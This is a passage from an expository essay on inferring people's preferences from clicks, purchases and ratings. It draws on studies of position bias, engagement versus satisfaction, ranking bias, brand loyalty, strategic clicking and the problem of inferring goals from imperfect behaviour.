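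It is hard to find out how many people saw each item. Eye-tracking studies measured this for search results and led to better rankings, as Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) recount in *The Inversion Problem*. Most websites have to estimate it from clicks. Suppose a site always lists Amber first and Birch second, and 20 per cent of visitors click on Amber and 10 per cent on Birch. These clicks are consistent with 80 per cent of visitors seeing the first place and 20 per cent the second, which would make Birch twice as attractive as Amber. They are also consistent with everyone seeing both, which would make Amber twice as attractive as Birch.

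The site could find out by swapping the two coffees for a week. Suppose Amber then gets clicks from 5 per cent of visitors in second place, and Birch from 40 per cent in first place. Each coffee gets four times as many clicks in first place as in second, so four times as many people must see the first place. Birch is twice as attractive as Amber, because it gets twice as many clicks in the same place. Its exact score remains unknown, because the clicks would also fit if only 40 per cent of visitors saw the first place and 10 per cent saw the second.

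*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows when this kind of reasoning succeeds for a model that many companies use. The model adds a score for an item's position to a score for its relevance and converts the total into a probability of a click. If every item appears in only one position, an analyst can raise a position's score and lower its item's score by the same amount without changing any prediction. Swapping items between positions removes this ambiguity, and a site doesn't need to swap every pair of positions. If it swaps some items between first and second place and others between second and third, it can also compare first and third place. Without any swaps, the site can compare similar items that appeared in different positions, if similar items have similar appeal.

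These corrections depend on an accurate model of how people click. People may also click on the top result because they trust the search engine to put the best one there, and dividing by the chance of being seen doesn't remove that effect. In simulations, Hager and colleagues found that when a model describes users imperfectly, the site's own ranking can make the model's errors worse. The corrections also rely on averages across visitors. If one woman always reads to the bottom of the page, dividing her clicks by the average visitor's chance of seeing each item would exaggerate her interest in items near the bottom.

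### The inversion problem

Even after a perfect correction for position, click data show only how often people click on what they see. Kleinberg and colleagues call it an "inversion problem" when the goal is to learn about a mental state that behavioural data don't measure directly. They compare the analyst to a submarine commander who knows only how long sonar echoes take to return and needs physics to convert those times into distances. The analyst likewise needs a theory of how people's wants lead to their clicks before he can infer the wants from the clicks. More click data will help him predict clicks, but it won't provide that theory.

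The paper's main example is an imaginary "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't stop eating Doritos when they are in front of him, so he keeps only a few small bags in the house. The pantry replaces them with large bags, and he eats far more than he wants to. It predicts his eating correctly but gets his preferences wrong. His earlier purchases of small bags were better evidence of what he wanted, because he made them when he had no open bag in front of him.

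Psychologists distinguish automatic choices, which people make quickly and with little thought, from deliberate ones. Kleinberg and colleagues use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, though they admit that nobody can measure true preferences. They point out that automatic choices often serve people well, especially in familiar situations.

A standing priority can be automatic too. A man may scan every news page for football scores without thinking, and even wish he didn't, but he is still looking for them and giving them weight. His clicks may be good evidence of that priority but not of what he would choose on reflection. The pantry owner differs because he eats the Doritos in front of him without having looked for them.

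Browsing records can also make people seem fonder of the familiar than they are. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that people tend to explore too little, so their past choices understate how much they like variety. If a site recommends only more of what someone has already read, her later clicks will make it look as if she wants nothing else.

### When longer visits leave people worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of this conflict. A person on a social media site looks at one item after another. Her deliberate side wants to see some of them and then leave, but her impulsive side sometimes moves on to the next item before she can decide. The model uses four quantities:

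- v is the average value of an item to her deliberate side while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what she could be doing elsewhere in the time that one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that her deliberate side is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item triggers her impulsive side, which the researchers call "moreishness".

Her deliberate side stays interested for 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Her impulsive side then keeps her on the site for another p ÷ (1 − p) items on average, each of which costs her W. Adding the two parts gives

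expected benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

expected number of items = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p).

If the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't visit the site. The table shows some results when v is 3 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
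| Still more moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

Suppose the site changes its content and the average visit grows from two items to five. Its managers can't tell from the length of visits alone whether the benefit to her has risen to 10 or fallen to 1. If they keep making the content more moreish, her visits will get longer until p passes 0.8, when she will abruptly quit. The model explains how someone could be among a site's heaviest users shortly before deleting her account.

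Longer visits can be a bad sign even when impulse plays no part. People may keep watching a long series of instructional videos because they haven't yet learned what they came for, when one short video would have been enough.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how satisfied they are after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop consuming. Their results are theoretical, and they treat a person's deliberate preferences as her real ones, though someone who thinks she plans her evenings too strictly might disagree.

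It is also unclear which traces are most automatic. In the related model in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), people decide deliberately whether to engage with a recommendation, but how long they stay is automatic. *The Inversion Problem* suggests that clicking may be more automatic than reading an article to the end. The answer probably depends on the site, since finishing a difficult article takes effort and letting the next video play takes none. Some people also click strategically to influence what a site shows them later.

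### Biased rankings from hurried choices

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether automatic choices make rankings less faithful to what people want. They studied own-group bias, the tendency to favour people like oneself. In a laboratory experiment, 981 participants each chose four films from a list of 42. Every film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a fast-moving countdown, while others had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty.

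Participants with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the stranger belonged to their own group, and rushed participants were 3.1 points more likely. This result did not replicate in a second experiment with 753 white men, where the differences were 0.8 points without the rush and 0.5 points with it, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

The researchers then used the choices to train software that ranked films for other participants. Software trained on the first experiment's rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, compared with about one place for software trained on the unhurried choices. In the second experiment, the figures were 3.3 and 1.9 places. Small differences in choices can produce larger differences in rankings because the software averages out much of the random variation across many similar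 people and films. Only the first experiment provided evidence that hurry makes people's own choices more biased.

Agan and colleagues then audited two Facebook rankings. News Feed ranks posts by a user's friends, and People You May Know ranks people she might add as friends. In a survey, 300 American users reported deliberating more about adding friends than about reacting to posts, on all nine measures.

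In the News Feed audit, 662 American users shared their screens with an interviewer. They went through the first 60 posts in their feed and rated how much they wanted to see each post by a person. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, those by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher on average. The researchers detected no such bias in the friend suggestions shown to 436 users, and could rule out a same-race advantage of more than 0.187 places.

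In India, the researchers compared posts by Hindu and Muslim friends in a sample of 200 users. Posts by friends of the user's own religion appeared 1.11 places higher in News Feed. They again detected no bias in friend suggestions, but the sample was too small to rule out an advantage of as much as 0.84 places.

We would expect these results if Facebook's software picks up bias from automatic behaviour, but they don't prove that it does. The researchers couldn't inspect the software, and the two rankings differ in more than how much thought people give them. Users also rated posts by how much they wanted to see them, but rated suggested friends by how familiar they were.

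People's behaviour online can differ from what they say they want. In a study of 104 American Facebook users, friends of the user's own race had written 44.7 per cent of the ten posts users said they most wanted to see, 50.5 per cent of the first ten Facebook showed them, and 59.9 per cent of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. If the users rated posts honestly, an observer who relied on their reactions and comments would overestimate how much they wanted to hear from people of their own race. Users might have hidden a bias in their ratings, but none of the 50 people the researchers asked guessed that the study was about race.

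Agan and colleagues propose two fixes. A company could ask a small sample of users what they want to see, find the kinds of content where their behaviour differs from their answers, and adjust everyone's rankings accordingly. This assumes the gap is similar for similar people and content. The company could also compare a more automatic behaviour, such as pausing over a post, with a less automatic one, such as commenting, and estimate what people would do if they deliberated fully. *The Inversion Problem* warns that this estimate requires a psychological model, because the data can't show whether bias keeps shrinking at the same rate beyond the most deliberate behaviour recorded.

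### Using one button as an anchor

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, looked for one behaviour with a clear enough meaning to help interpret the others. They chose the "See less often" button on Twitter notifications, which they call an anchor, and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

Suppose, with invented figures, that people press the button on 2 per cent of the notifications they don't value and on none of those they do. If they press it on 0.2 per cent of the notifications they replied to, a tenth of those must be notifications they didn't value. So there is a 90 per cent probability that a person valued a notification they replied to. An analyst can do the same calculation for clicks, shares and any other behaviour.

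The method needs three further assumptions about the button. Whatever else a person has done, her chance of pressing it must depend on whether she values the notification. Pressing it must not cause any of her other recorded behaviour. And a press must be equally strong evidence whether or not she opened the notification beforehand. The researchers also assumed that people valued half of the notifications Twitter's software chose for them and none of those Twitter sent at random. The second figure must be too low, since some random notifications were surely welcome.

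The model used three days of data on Twitter notifications to estimate the probability that a person valued a notification, given what they did with it. The probability was 93 per cent if they replied, 84 per cent if they followed a link, 77 per cent if they watched a video and 65 per cent if they clicked on the notification.

Another version of the model gave an estimate of only 32 per cent for a click, which would mean that clicking on a notification is a sign of not valuing it. That version did not account for how often people open a notification to find out what it is before pressing the button to ask for fewer like it. People therefore press the button more often for notifications they have clicked, even if they value them as much as others. Allowing for this raised the estimate to 65 per cent.

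Milli and colleagues checked whether the order of the behaviours made sense, but did not compare the estimates with what users said they valued, though they recommend surveys as a further test. The anchor may also fail to separate value from temptation, because someone who can't resist celebrity gossip may never ask to see less of it. The estimates are also averages across users. The researchers note that people sometimes reply to a post because it makes them angry, so 93 per cent would be far too high for someone who replies mainly to argue.

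### Separating temptation from enrichment

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, try to measure temptation by comparing what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. Their model gives each item two scores for each person. Enrichment is the value she gets from it, and temptation is its immediate appeal. Both affect her choices and her ratings, but with different weights:

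choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

rating score = f × enrichment + (1 − f) × temptation.

The researchers assume that f is larger than c for everyone, because people think more carefully when they rate something than when they choose it. Suppose c is 0.25 and f is 0.75, and a woman can watch either a documentary or a cat video.

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
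|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Cat video | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

She would choose the cat video but give the documentary a higher rating. An analyst who knew both weights could recover the enrichment scores, which in this example equal 1.5 × rating score − 0.5 × choice score. If he wrongly believed that ratings depended only on enrichment, he would estimate the documentary's enrichment at 6.5 instead of 8 and the cat video's at 3.5 instead of 2. If f and c were equal, each item's two scores would match, and he couldn't separate enrichment from temptation.

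With real data, software has to estimate the weights and the scores together. Anwar and colleagues tested their method on simulated people who behaved as the model assumes, and then on film ratings from the website MovieLens. Because MovieLens doesn't record which films people chose from a set of recommendations, the researchers simulated those choices. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. Their recommendations gave users more enrichment than recommendations based on ratings or clicks alone, but neither test could show whether real people's ratings are more reflective than their choices. Ratings may instead reflect what people think they should like, as when someone gives a slow classic five stars because she thinks she ought to admire it.

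The model also accounts for what people could be doing instead. One of the researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, and returned it unwatched four months later, but eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight. An airline's log would have recorded that viewing but not the earlier evenings when something else seemed more appealing.

### Recommending what people would ideally choose

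A more direct method is to ask people what they would like to want. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) asked 898 people to rate how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They also marked which articles they were inclined to read now or save for later. The researchers trained software to predict both kinds of rating for ten articles from people's responses to the other 42.

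They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants, based on predicted actual preferences, predicted ideal preferences or chance. The main comparison covered the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed. Everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it, and answered questions, most of them on a seven-point scale.

| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
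|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People were less likely to choose the recommendations based on their ideal preferences and enjoyed them less, but felt better off for having read them. They were also willing to pay about 19 per cent more for the service. The experiment is good evidence that actual and ideal preferences differ and that software can predict the difference. It is weaker evidence that people really were better off, because they read only one article and judged the benefit themselves. A person who thinks she ought to read about personal finance may say both that she would ideally read such an article and that it did her good.

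An ideal preference also may not be a standing priority. Suppose someone wishes she read more serious journalism but never looks for any. Recommending it may help her, but her wish doesn't describe what guides her choices now.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) surveys people's values and reorders their Twitter feeds to match. A feed might promote posts that express achievement and dominance, or posts that express humility. The paper warns that people's values may not match what they want to see. Someone who values humility may not want to read about it. The software is also limited to posts that Twitter's own ranking has already selected.

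Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 American social media users aged 19 to 24. The participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources marked as poor by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. The participants then put together a news feed for an imaginary person and considered it more satisfying than a feed designed to maximise engagement. The researchers had excluded people who showed no gap between what they said and what they did, so the study can't show how common such gaps are. It also can't show what the participants would have clicked on in a feed of their own.

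A larger study, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), asked 806 Twitter users about tweets from their own timelines. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

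Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had selected, even though earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the site. When the researchers reordered the tweets by users' survey answers, the top ones were less angry, partisan and hostile to political opponents. But they may also have been closer to the users' own views, so a feed based on what people say they want could reinforce those views. The researchers made the reordered feed after the survey and nobody browsed it, so they could not tell whether people would have kept using it.

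## Rival explanations of the same behaviour

The same behaviour can have several causes, which is why people's clicks can differ from what they say they want and why purchases are ambiguous too. Suppose Hana has bought aspirin twenty times and has chosen Bayer, the leading brand, every time. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) gives 2013 prices from the American pharmacy chain CVS, where a hundred Bayer tablets cost $6.29 and a hundred store-brand tablets with the same active ingredient, dose and directions cost $1.99. At those prices, Hana pays $4.30 extra for every hundred tablets.

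At least five explanations fit her receipts.

| Explanation | Why she buys Bayer | What would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Priority on quality | She knows the facts and will pay a lot for a small advantage. | She keeps buying Bayer after learning that the drug is the same, but leaves it if a reliable test rates another brand higher. |
| False belief | She thinks the store brand is much less safe or effective. | She changes brands when she learns that the drug is the same. |
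| Lack of money or options | Her local shop sells only Bayer, and she can't afford to travel to another. | She changes brands once she can get the cheaper one. |
| Habit | She repeats her last purchase. | After a shortage forces her to buy another brand, she stays with it. |
| Wish to be seen | She wants other people to think she buys the best. | She buys the store brand when nobody will see it. |

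A false belief is especially hard to distinguish from a priority on quality. In Bronnenberg and colleagues' model, a shopper buys the national brand if she thinks its advantage is worth at least the extra price. Using the attribute weights a for price and b for quality, she buys Bayer if

(b ÷ a) × quality gap she believes in ≥ extra price.

Suppose Hana would pay $10 for a star of quality and correctly thinks Bayer is half a star better. The advantage is worth $5 to her, so she pays the extra $4.30. A shopper who would pay only $2 for a star, but wrongly thinks Bayer is two and a half stars better, also values the advantage at $5. Both would stop buying Bayer if it cost over $5 more, so an observer couldn't tell them apart even by watching them respond to a long series of price changes. The observer would have to find out what each of them believes.

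### What pharmacists buy

Bronnenberg and colleagues studied whether people who know more about a product still pay extra for the brand. They combined American households' purchases from 2004 to 2011 with surveys of the same households. One survey asked for the active ingredients of five well-known painkillers. The average respondent got 59 per cent right, compared with 89 per cent for pharmacists.

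National brands made up 26 per cent of the headache remedies that the average household bought, but only 9 per cent of those bought by households where a pharmacist did most of the shopping. The data cover whole households, so other members may have chosen some of the national brands in that 9 per cent. For pharmacists who lived alone, the figure was 5 per cent, though there were only 22 of them.

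The researchers then compared shoppers with similar incomes and family circumstances who used the same chain in the same area and quarter. Those who knew all five ingredients were 19 percentage points more likely to buy a store brand than those who knew none. After also controlling for ingredient knowledge, the researchers found that shoppers who agreed most strongly that store brands are "just as safe" were 21 points more likely to buy one than everyone else.

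These differences don't prove that knowledge changes what people buy. Someone who wants to save money may read the ingredients to check that the cheap tablets will do, in which case her priority on price led to her knowledge. Occupation is better evidence, because hardly anyone becomes a pharmacist to save money on aspirin. Pharmacists and physicians were 15 percentage points more likely to buy store brands than similar shoppers outside health care. The difference was about as large among people who were not currently employed, so free samples and staff discounts are unlikely to explain it.

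Pharmacists and physicians might still be thriftier than other people. If so, we would expect them to buy more store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda too, but the researchers found no such difference. This check is imperfect because store brands of these products cost only about 8 per cent less than national brands, which leaves little to save. Even so, expertise made a difference for chefs, who bought store brands of these products 77 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the average shopper.

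Bronnenberg and colleagues conclude that misinformation and related mistakes explain much of the extra money people pay for branded painkillers. Their conclusion assumes that experts and other people would benefit equally from the brand. That assumption could be wrong, because brands can have placebo effects. If Hana's faith in Bayer makes it relieve her headaches better, she is right that it works better for her, and persuading her otherwise could leave her worse off.

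The result also varies by product. Across 241 categories of food and drink, being a chef reduced the probability of buying a national brand by an average of only 2 per cent. Chefs evidently find many food brands worth paying for. Always buying the leading brand is therefore better evidence of a mistaken belief for aspirin than for most foods.

Hana's record is unusual even for painkiller purchases. Among households that bought headache remedies more than once, 16 per cent bought only national brands, 31 per cent bought only store brands, and the rest bought both. The study can't show which of the households that bought only national brands were mistaken.

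### Missing alternatives

Hana's receipts would look the same if her shop sold no other aspirin. Most American shoppers are unlikely to be in that position. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that 82 per cent of national-brand headache remedies, by volume, were bought where the same shop had sold a cheaper store-brand equivalent during the same quarter. The figure falls to 62 per cent if the store-brand sale has to be in the same week, but that may be too low, because an equivalent could have been on the shelf without anyone buying it. Only 3.6 per cent of surveyed households said that no store brand had been available when they last bought a headache remedy.

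These figures are averages, and Hana's shop may be an exception. An observer could check whether it had the store brand in stock on the days she bought aspirin. Even if it did, she may not have noticed the store brand on a low shelf, and her receipts would be the same as if it had been out of stock.

A lack of money usually makes people more likely to buy store brands. In the same data, a 10 per cent rise in household income reduced the probability of buying a store brand by about 0.3 percentage points. Poverty is therefore a more likely explanation for a basket full of the cheapest brands than for Hana's Bayer. It could still affect her indirectly if she can't afford the bus fare to a cheaper shop. If she started buying the store brand as soon as a discount shop opened nearby, her earlier receipts would be weak evidence of how much she cares about quality.

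### Habit and lasting taste

People who buy a brand once are more likely to buy it again. They may consistently prefer that brand, say Bayer, or the first purchase may itself make the next one more likely, which economists call state dependence. Either could produce the same repeated purchases.

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, found that past purchases still affected brand choice after they allowed for differences in taste between households. They tested three explanations. Buying or using a brand may make a person like it more, which they call loyalty. She may also stick with it to avoid searching for alternatives, or because she has learned how good it is but not how good the others are. Their data fitted loyalty but not searching or learning.

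A more direct test would force someone to change brands and then let her choose freely again. If she stayed with the new brand, state dependence alone could explain her earlier loyalty. If she went straight back, a lasting preference would be the better explanation. In *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, Levine and Seiler (2022) used hurricanes as a natural version of this test, because people stock up on bottled water before a storm and some brands sell out. According to their column for VoxEU, a website for economists, they used storm-tracking records and sudden rises in sales to find areas where this had probably happened, then followed the purchases of households there.

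Brand loyalty fell sharply while shops were running out of bottled water, but households returned to their previous buying patterns immediately after the hurricane. Levine and Seiler found no evidence of state dependence, although the usual method, which relies on price changes, showed it for the same product. Their test doesn't rule out habit altogether. A few emergency purchases may not be enough to form a new habit, and people may be more attached to a medicine than to a brand of water.

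If Hana went back to Bayer straight after a shortage, we could be fairly sure that she wasn't just repeating her last purchase. She might still have gone back because she prioritises quality, holds a false belief or wants to be seen.

Migration provides evidence about much longer periods. Suppose a man grows up where one brand of coffee dominates and moves to a city where another does. He now sees the same shelves, prices and advertisements as his neighbours. If he still buys the first brand more often than they do, the reason is probably his past. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012) used such moves to separate the effects of past experience from those of current conditions. They found that brand preferences last a long time and explain 40 per cent of the geographic variation in brands' market shares.

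These results are compatible with the hurricane study, because one unusual purchase may have little effect even if years of exposure have a large one. Hana may buy Bayer because her parents always kept it in the bathroom. If she looks for the name on the shelf and picks Bayer because of it, she has a standing priority about the brand. An observer would be wrong to call this a priority on quality unless she also used quality to choose between brands.

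### Acting for an audience

People may behave differently when they know that someone is watching, and this can affect all three kinds of record. Suppose a woman prepares jokes for meetings that her director attends and makes none when the director is away. Her colleagues may correctly report that she is witty and tries to be, but she is looking for chances to impress the director. That is also a standing priority, even if she keeps it up only to get promoted. To find it, an observer would have to compare meetings with and without the director.

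People usually take aspirin in private, so the presence of an audience is unlikely to explain most choices of brand. That explanation would be more plausible if Hana kept Bayer on her desk and the store brand at home. People more often choose food and drink in front of others. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) compare Amartya Sen's polite cake-eater with diners who order the second-cheapest wine, perhaps because they believe the cheapest is undrinkable.

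A diner might also order the second-cheapest wine to avoid looking mean. We could test this by looking at which wine he buys online to drink alone. If he still avoids the cheapest bottle, he probably doubts its quality. If he buys it, he probably worried about what the waiter or his companions would think.

People may choose what to click partly to influence what the software shows them next. Suppose a woman would enjoy a cat video and values it at 3. She believes that if she clicks on it, her next nine recommendations will all be cat videos, which she would value at 1 each because she would tire of them. If she ignores it, she expects nine varied videos worth 2 each. Clicking is worth 3 + 9 = 12 to her, and ignoring the video is worth 0 + 18 = 18. She therefore ignores it, and her record wrongly suggests that it didn't interest her. If this were her last visit to the site, she would click.

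In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people adjust their behaviour in this way. They built a music player and analysed data from 657 participants, who each had two five-minute listening sessions. The software picked songs at random for everyone, so nothing participants did affected what they heard. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the software would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and told the rest nothing about how it worked.

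Participants who had heard about likes and dislikes liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who had heard about listening time. Participants who had heard about neither were in between. An analyst who didn't know what each group had been told might conclude from the records that the first group had much stronger opinions about music.

The researchers had also told a random half of the participants that they would get personalised recommendations at the end. The other half thought the study was about the public's taste in music. People who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs on average, skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think these participants were giving up some enjoyment to teach the software what they liked.

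Participants may instead have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people who expected recommendations also made 6.9 more clicks on controls such as pause and rewind, which weren't in the instructions. People who were told about listening time also used the like and dislike buttons less than people given no information, although the buttons weren't in their instructions either.

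If people were trying to improve their recommendations, information about what the software tracked should have affected them more when they expected to receive recommendations. The researchers found no strong evidence that it did. They suggest that participants relied on what they already believed about music services. The promise of recommendations may also have made the task more interesting, which could account for some of the extra clicking.

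In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they try to influence recommendations on the services they normally use. Some ignore things they like to avoid getting too many similar ones. Others browse in private mode or keep separate accounts for different moods. This behaviour is deliberate, unlike the automatic clicking that makes some records misleading.

A strategic click can still be good evidence of a priority. Someone who clicks "like" on a song only to get similar recommendations is revealing what she wants to hear in future. But to interpret the click, an analyst needs to know how she thinks the software works. If she believes it tracks only likes, she may watch cat videos for an hour without clicking "like" on any, and her viewing time will be a better guide to what she enjoys than her likes.

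### How many rankings would explain a person's choices?

In all five explanations of Hana's purchases, she ranks Bayer first when she shops. Some other people's choices don't fit any single ranking, and an observer may be tempted to explain them with several. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a person can use different rankings on different occasions, N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any pattern of choices among N options.

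The shopper who chose between Amber, Birch and Cedar coffee is an example. She bought Amber when all three were in stock or when only Cedar was missing, Birch when Amber was missing, and Cedar when Birch was missing. Two rankings explain everything she did:

- Amber, Birch, Cedar explains the first three choices.
- Cedar, Birch, Amber explains the fourth.

Such a list can be built for any number of options, starting from one that the person doesn't choose when everything is available, which here is Birch. The list has a ranking for each of the other options, with that option first and Birch second. Whenever she chooses something other than Birch, the ranking headed by that option explains the choice. Whenever she chooses Birch, at least one other option must be missing, so the ranking headed by a missing option explains the choice.

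This method works for any choices she could have made, so we learn nothing about her when it succeeds. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose finding the fewest rankings that fit the choices, and regard an explanation as less meaningful the more rankings it needs. They also prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the proportion of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings approaches zero.

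The proof counts every possible pattern of choices equally, including absurd ones that nobody follows, so it doesn't show that most people need that many rankings. Kalai and colleagues discuss a diner who chooses chicken over steak, but orders steak when frog's legs are also on the menu. Two rankings are enough to explain his choices, however many dishes there are. He may also take frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen, in which case they change his beliefs about the steak but not his priorities.

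The smallest number of rankings that can explain a person's choices is not always a good guide to what they are thinking. Kalai and colleagues prove that explaining someone who always chooses the second-best of N options takes log₂N rankings, rounded up to a whole number. If we describe 16 wines only by price, it takes four rankings to explain a diner who always orders the second-cheapest. None of these rankings includes his fear that the cheapest wine is undrinkable, which would by itself explain all his choices. To discover that fear, an observer needs information about the situation as well as the choices.

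### Goals and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise a deeper difficulty. They consider software that would learn people's goals from their behaviour, so that it could pursue those goals for them. The software would also have to learn how people turn goals into actions, including any mistakes they make along the way. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the planner, so that

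behaviour = planner applied to goals.

They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any goals, given a suitable planner. The following pairs would all make Hana buy Bayer.

| Her goal | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| Good pain relief | Sensibly, with some errors |
| Buying Bayer for its own sake | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By buying Bayer whatever her goals are |
| The worst possible pain relief | By choosing as if she wanted the opposite |

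More receipts would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including how she would answer questions. If Hana said she wanted good pain relief, someone could still claim that she always says the opposite of what she wants.

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. Reversing both the goal and the planner barely changes that length, because it only adds two minus signs. "She wants good pain relief and tries to get it" is therefore about as simple as "she wants bad pain relief and tries to avoid it".

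Simplicity may even favour the wrong explanation. "She wants to buy Bayer and does so" is very short because it only restates her behaviour as a goal. A realistic account of Hana would have to specify how strongly each of her biases affects each choice. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes the account longer, and they give informal arguments for it. Their results also depend on the programming language. In a contrived language, the realistic explanation could have the shortest program, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

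Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and often agree. They therefore don't conclude that goals are unknowable. They think such judgements are possible because people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For example, the logit model assumes that people usually choose what they like better and that their errors are random. Bronnenberg and colleagues make another such assumption when they treat experts' choices as the standard for everyone else. Behaviour alone can't prove these assumptions, but others can challenge them if the observer states them openly.

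### Narrowing the explanations for one shopper

Assumptions can also be useful when they don't settle the answer. Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, study how much of brand loyalty is due to habit. They don't assume a particular formula for people's preferences, so their data give a range of possible answers. Restrictions from economic theory and additional sources of variation narrow this range.

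Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, revives a point that the economists Block and Marschak made in 1960. If someone sometimes chooses one option and sometimes another, they may like the two almost equally or may have trouble seeing how they differ. Choices alone don't show which, so Caplin recommends also collecting evidence on what people believe, how long they take to decide and how they search. He would also record how people's choices change with facts that the researcher knows but they might not notice.

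A researcher could try this with Hana by offering her two brands of tablets whose labels state how quickly they dissolve. Bayer would be faster on some days and the store brand on others. If she usually took the faster tablets, she must be reading the labels and must care about speed. If she took Bayer every time, she might not be reading them, or something else about Bayer might matter more to her.

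We can combine several kinds of evidence with the same arithmetic as before. Suppose exactly one of the five explanations is true, and each starts with a probability of 20 per cent. The table gives invented probabilities for four observations under each explanation.

| Observation | Quality | False belief | No alternative | Habit | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She buys Bayer with a cheaper equivalent beside it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
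| She returns to Bayer straight after a shortage | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| She buys Bayer when nobody will see it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| She changes brands after learning that the drug is the same | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Probability of the explanation after all four** | **10%** | **82%** | **1%** | **5%** | **2%** |

Each number in the last row is the product of the four numbers above it, divided by the sum of all five products. This assumes that the observations are independent under each explanation.

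The first three observations make a lack of alternatives, habit and an audience less likely explanations, but it takes the fourth to distinguish a priority on quality from a false belief. If Hana had kept buying Bayer after learning about the ingredients, the probability of a priority on quality would have been 51 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for habit, the next most likely explanation, and 11 per cent for a false belief.

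The starting probabilities also matter. The pharmacist study supports giving false belief a starting probability above 20 per cent for aspirin, and its results for food support one below 20 per cent for breakfast cereal. The numbers in the table also depend on the normative assumption that someone who wants good pain relief will usually choose what she thinks provides it. An observer who thought Hana wanted bad pain relief would fill in the table differently.

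People can also have several reasons at once for the same purchase. Hana may have started buying Bayer because her parents did, and later come to believe it was safer than the store brand. If she then learned that the store brand contains the same drug, she might stop believing Bayer is safer but keep buying it out of habit. Asking her what she believes before and after she reads about the ingredients would reveal a change that her purchases did not.

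## When a person's priorities conflict

Whatever Hana's reason for buying Bayer, she ranks it first every time she shops. Iris has no fixed ranking of coffees, because she has never decided how much extra quality is worth to her. Some mornings she thinks of coffee as her one luxury and buys the best packet in the shop, and other mornings she thinks it silly to spend so much on a drink and buys the cheapest. The occasion doesn't explain her different choices, as it did for the man who bought coffee for himself on Mondays and for his aunt at Christmas.

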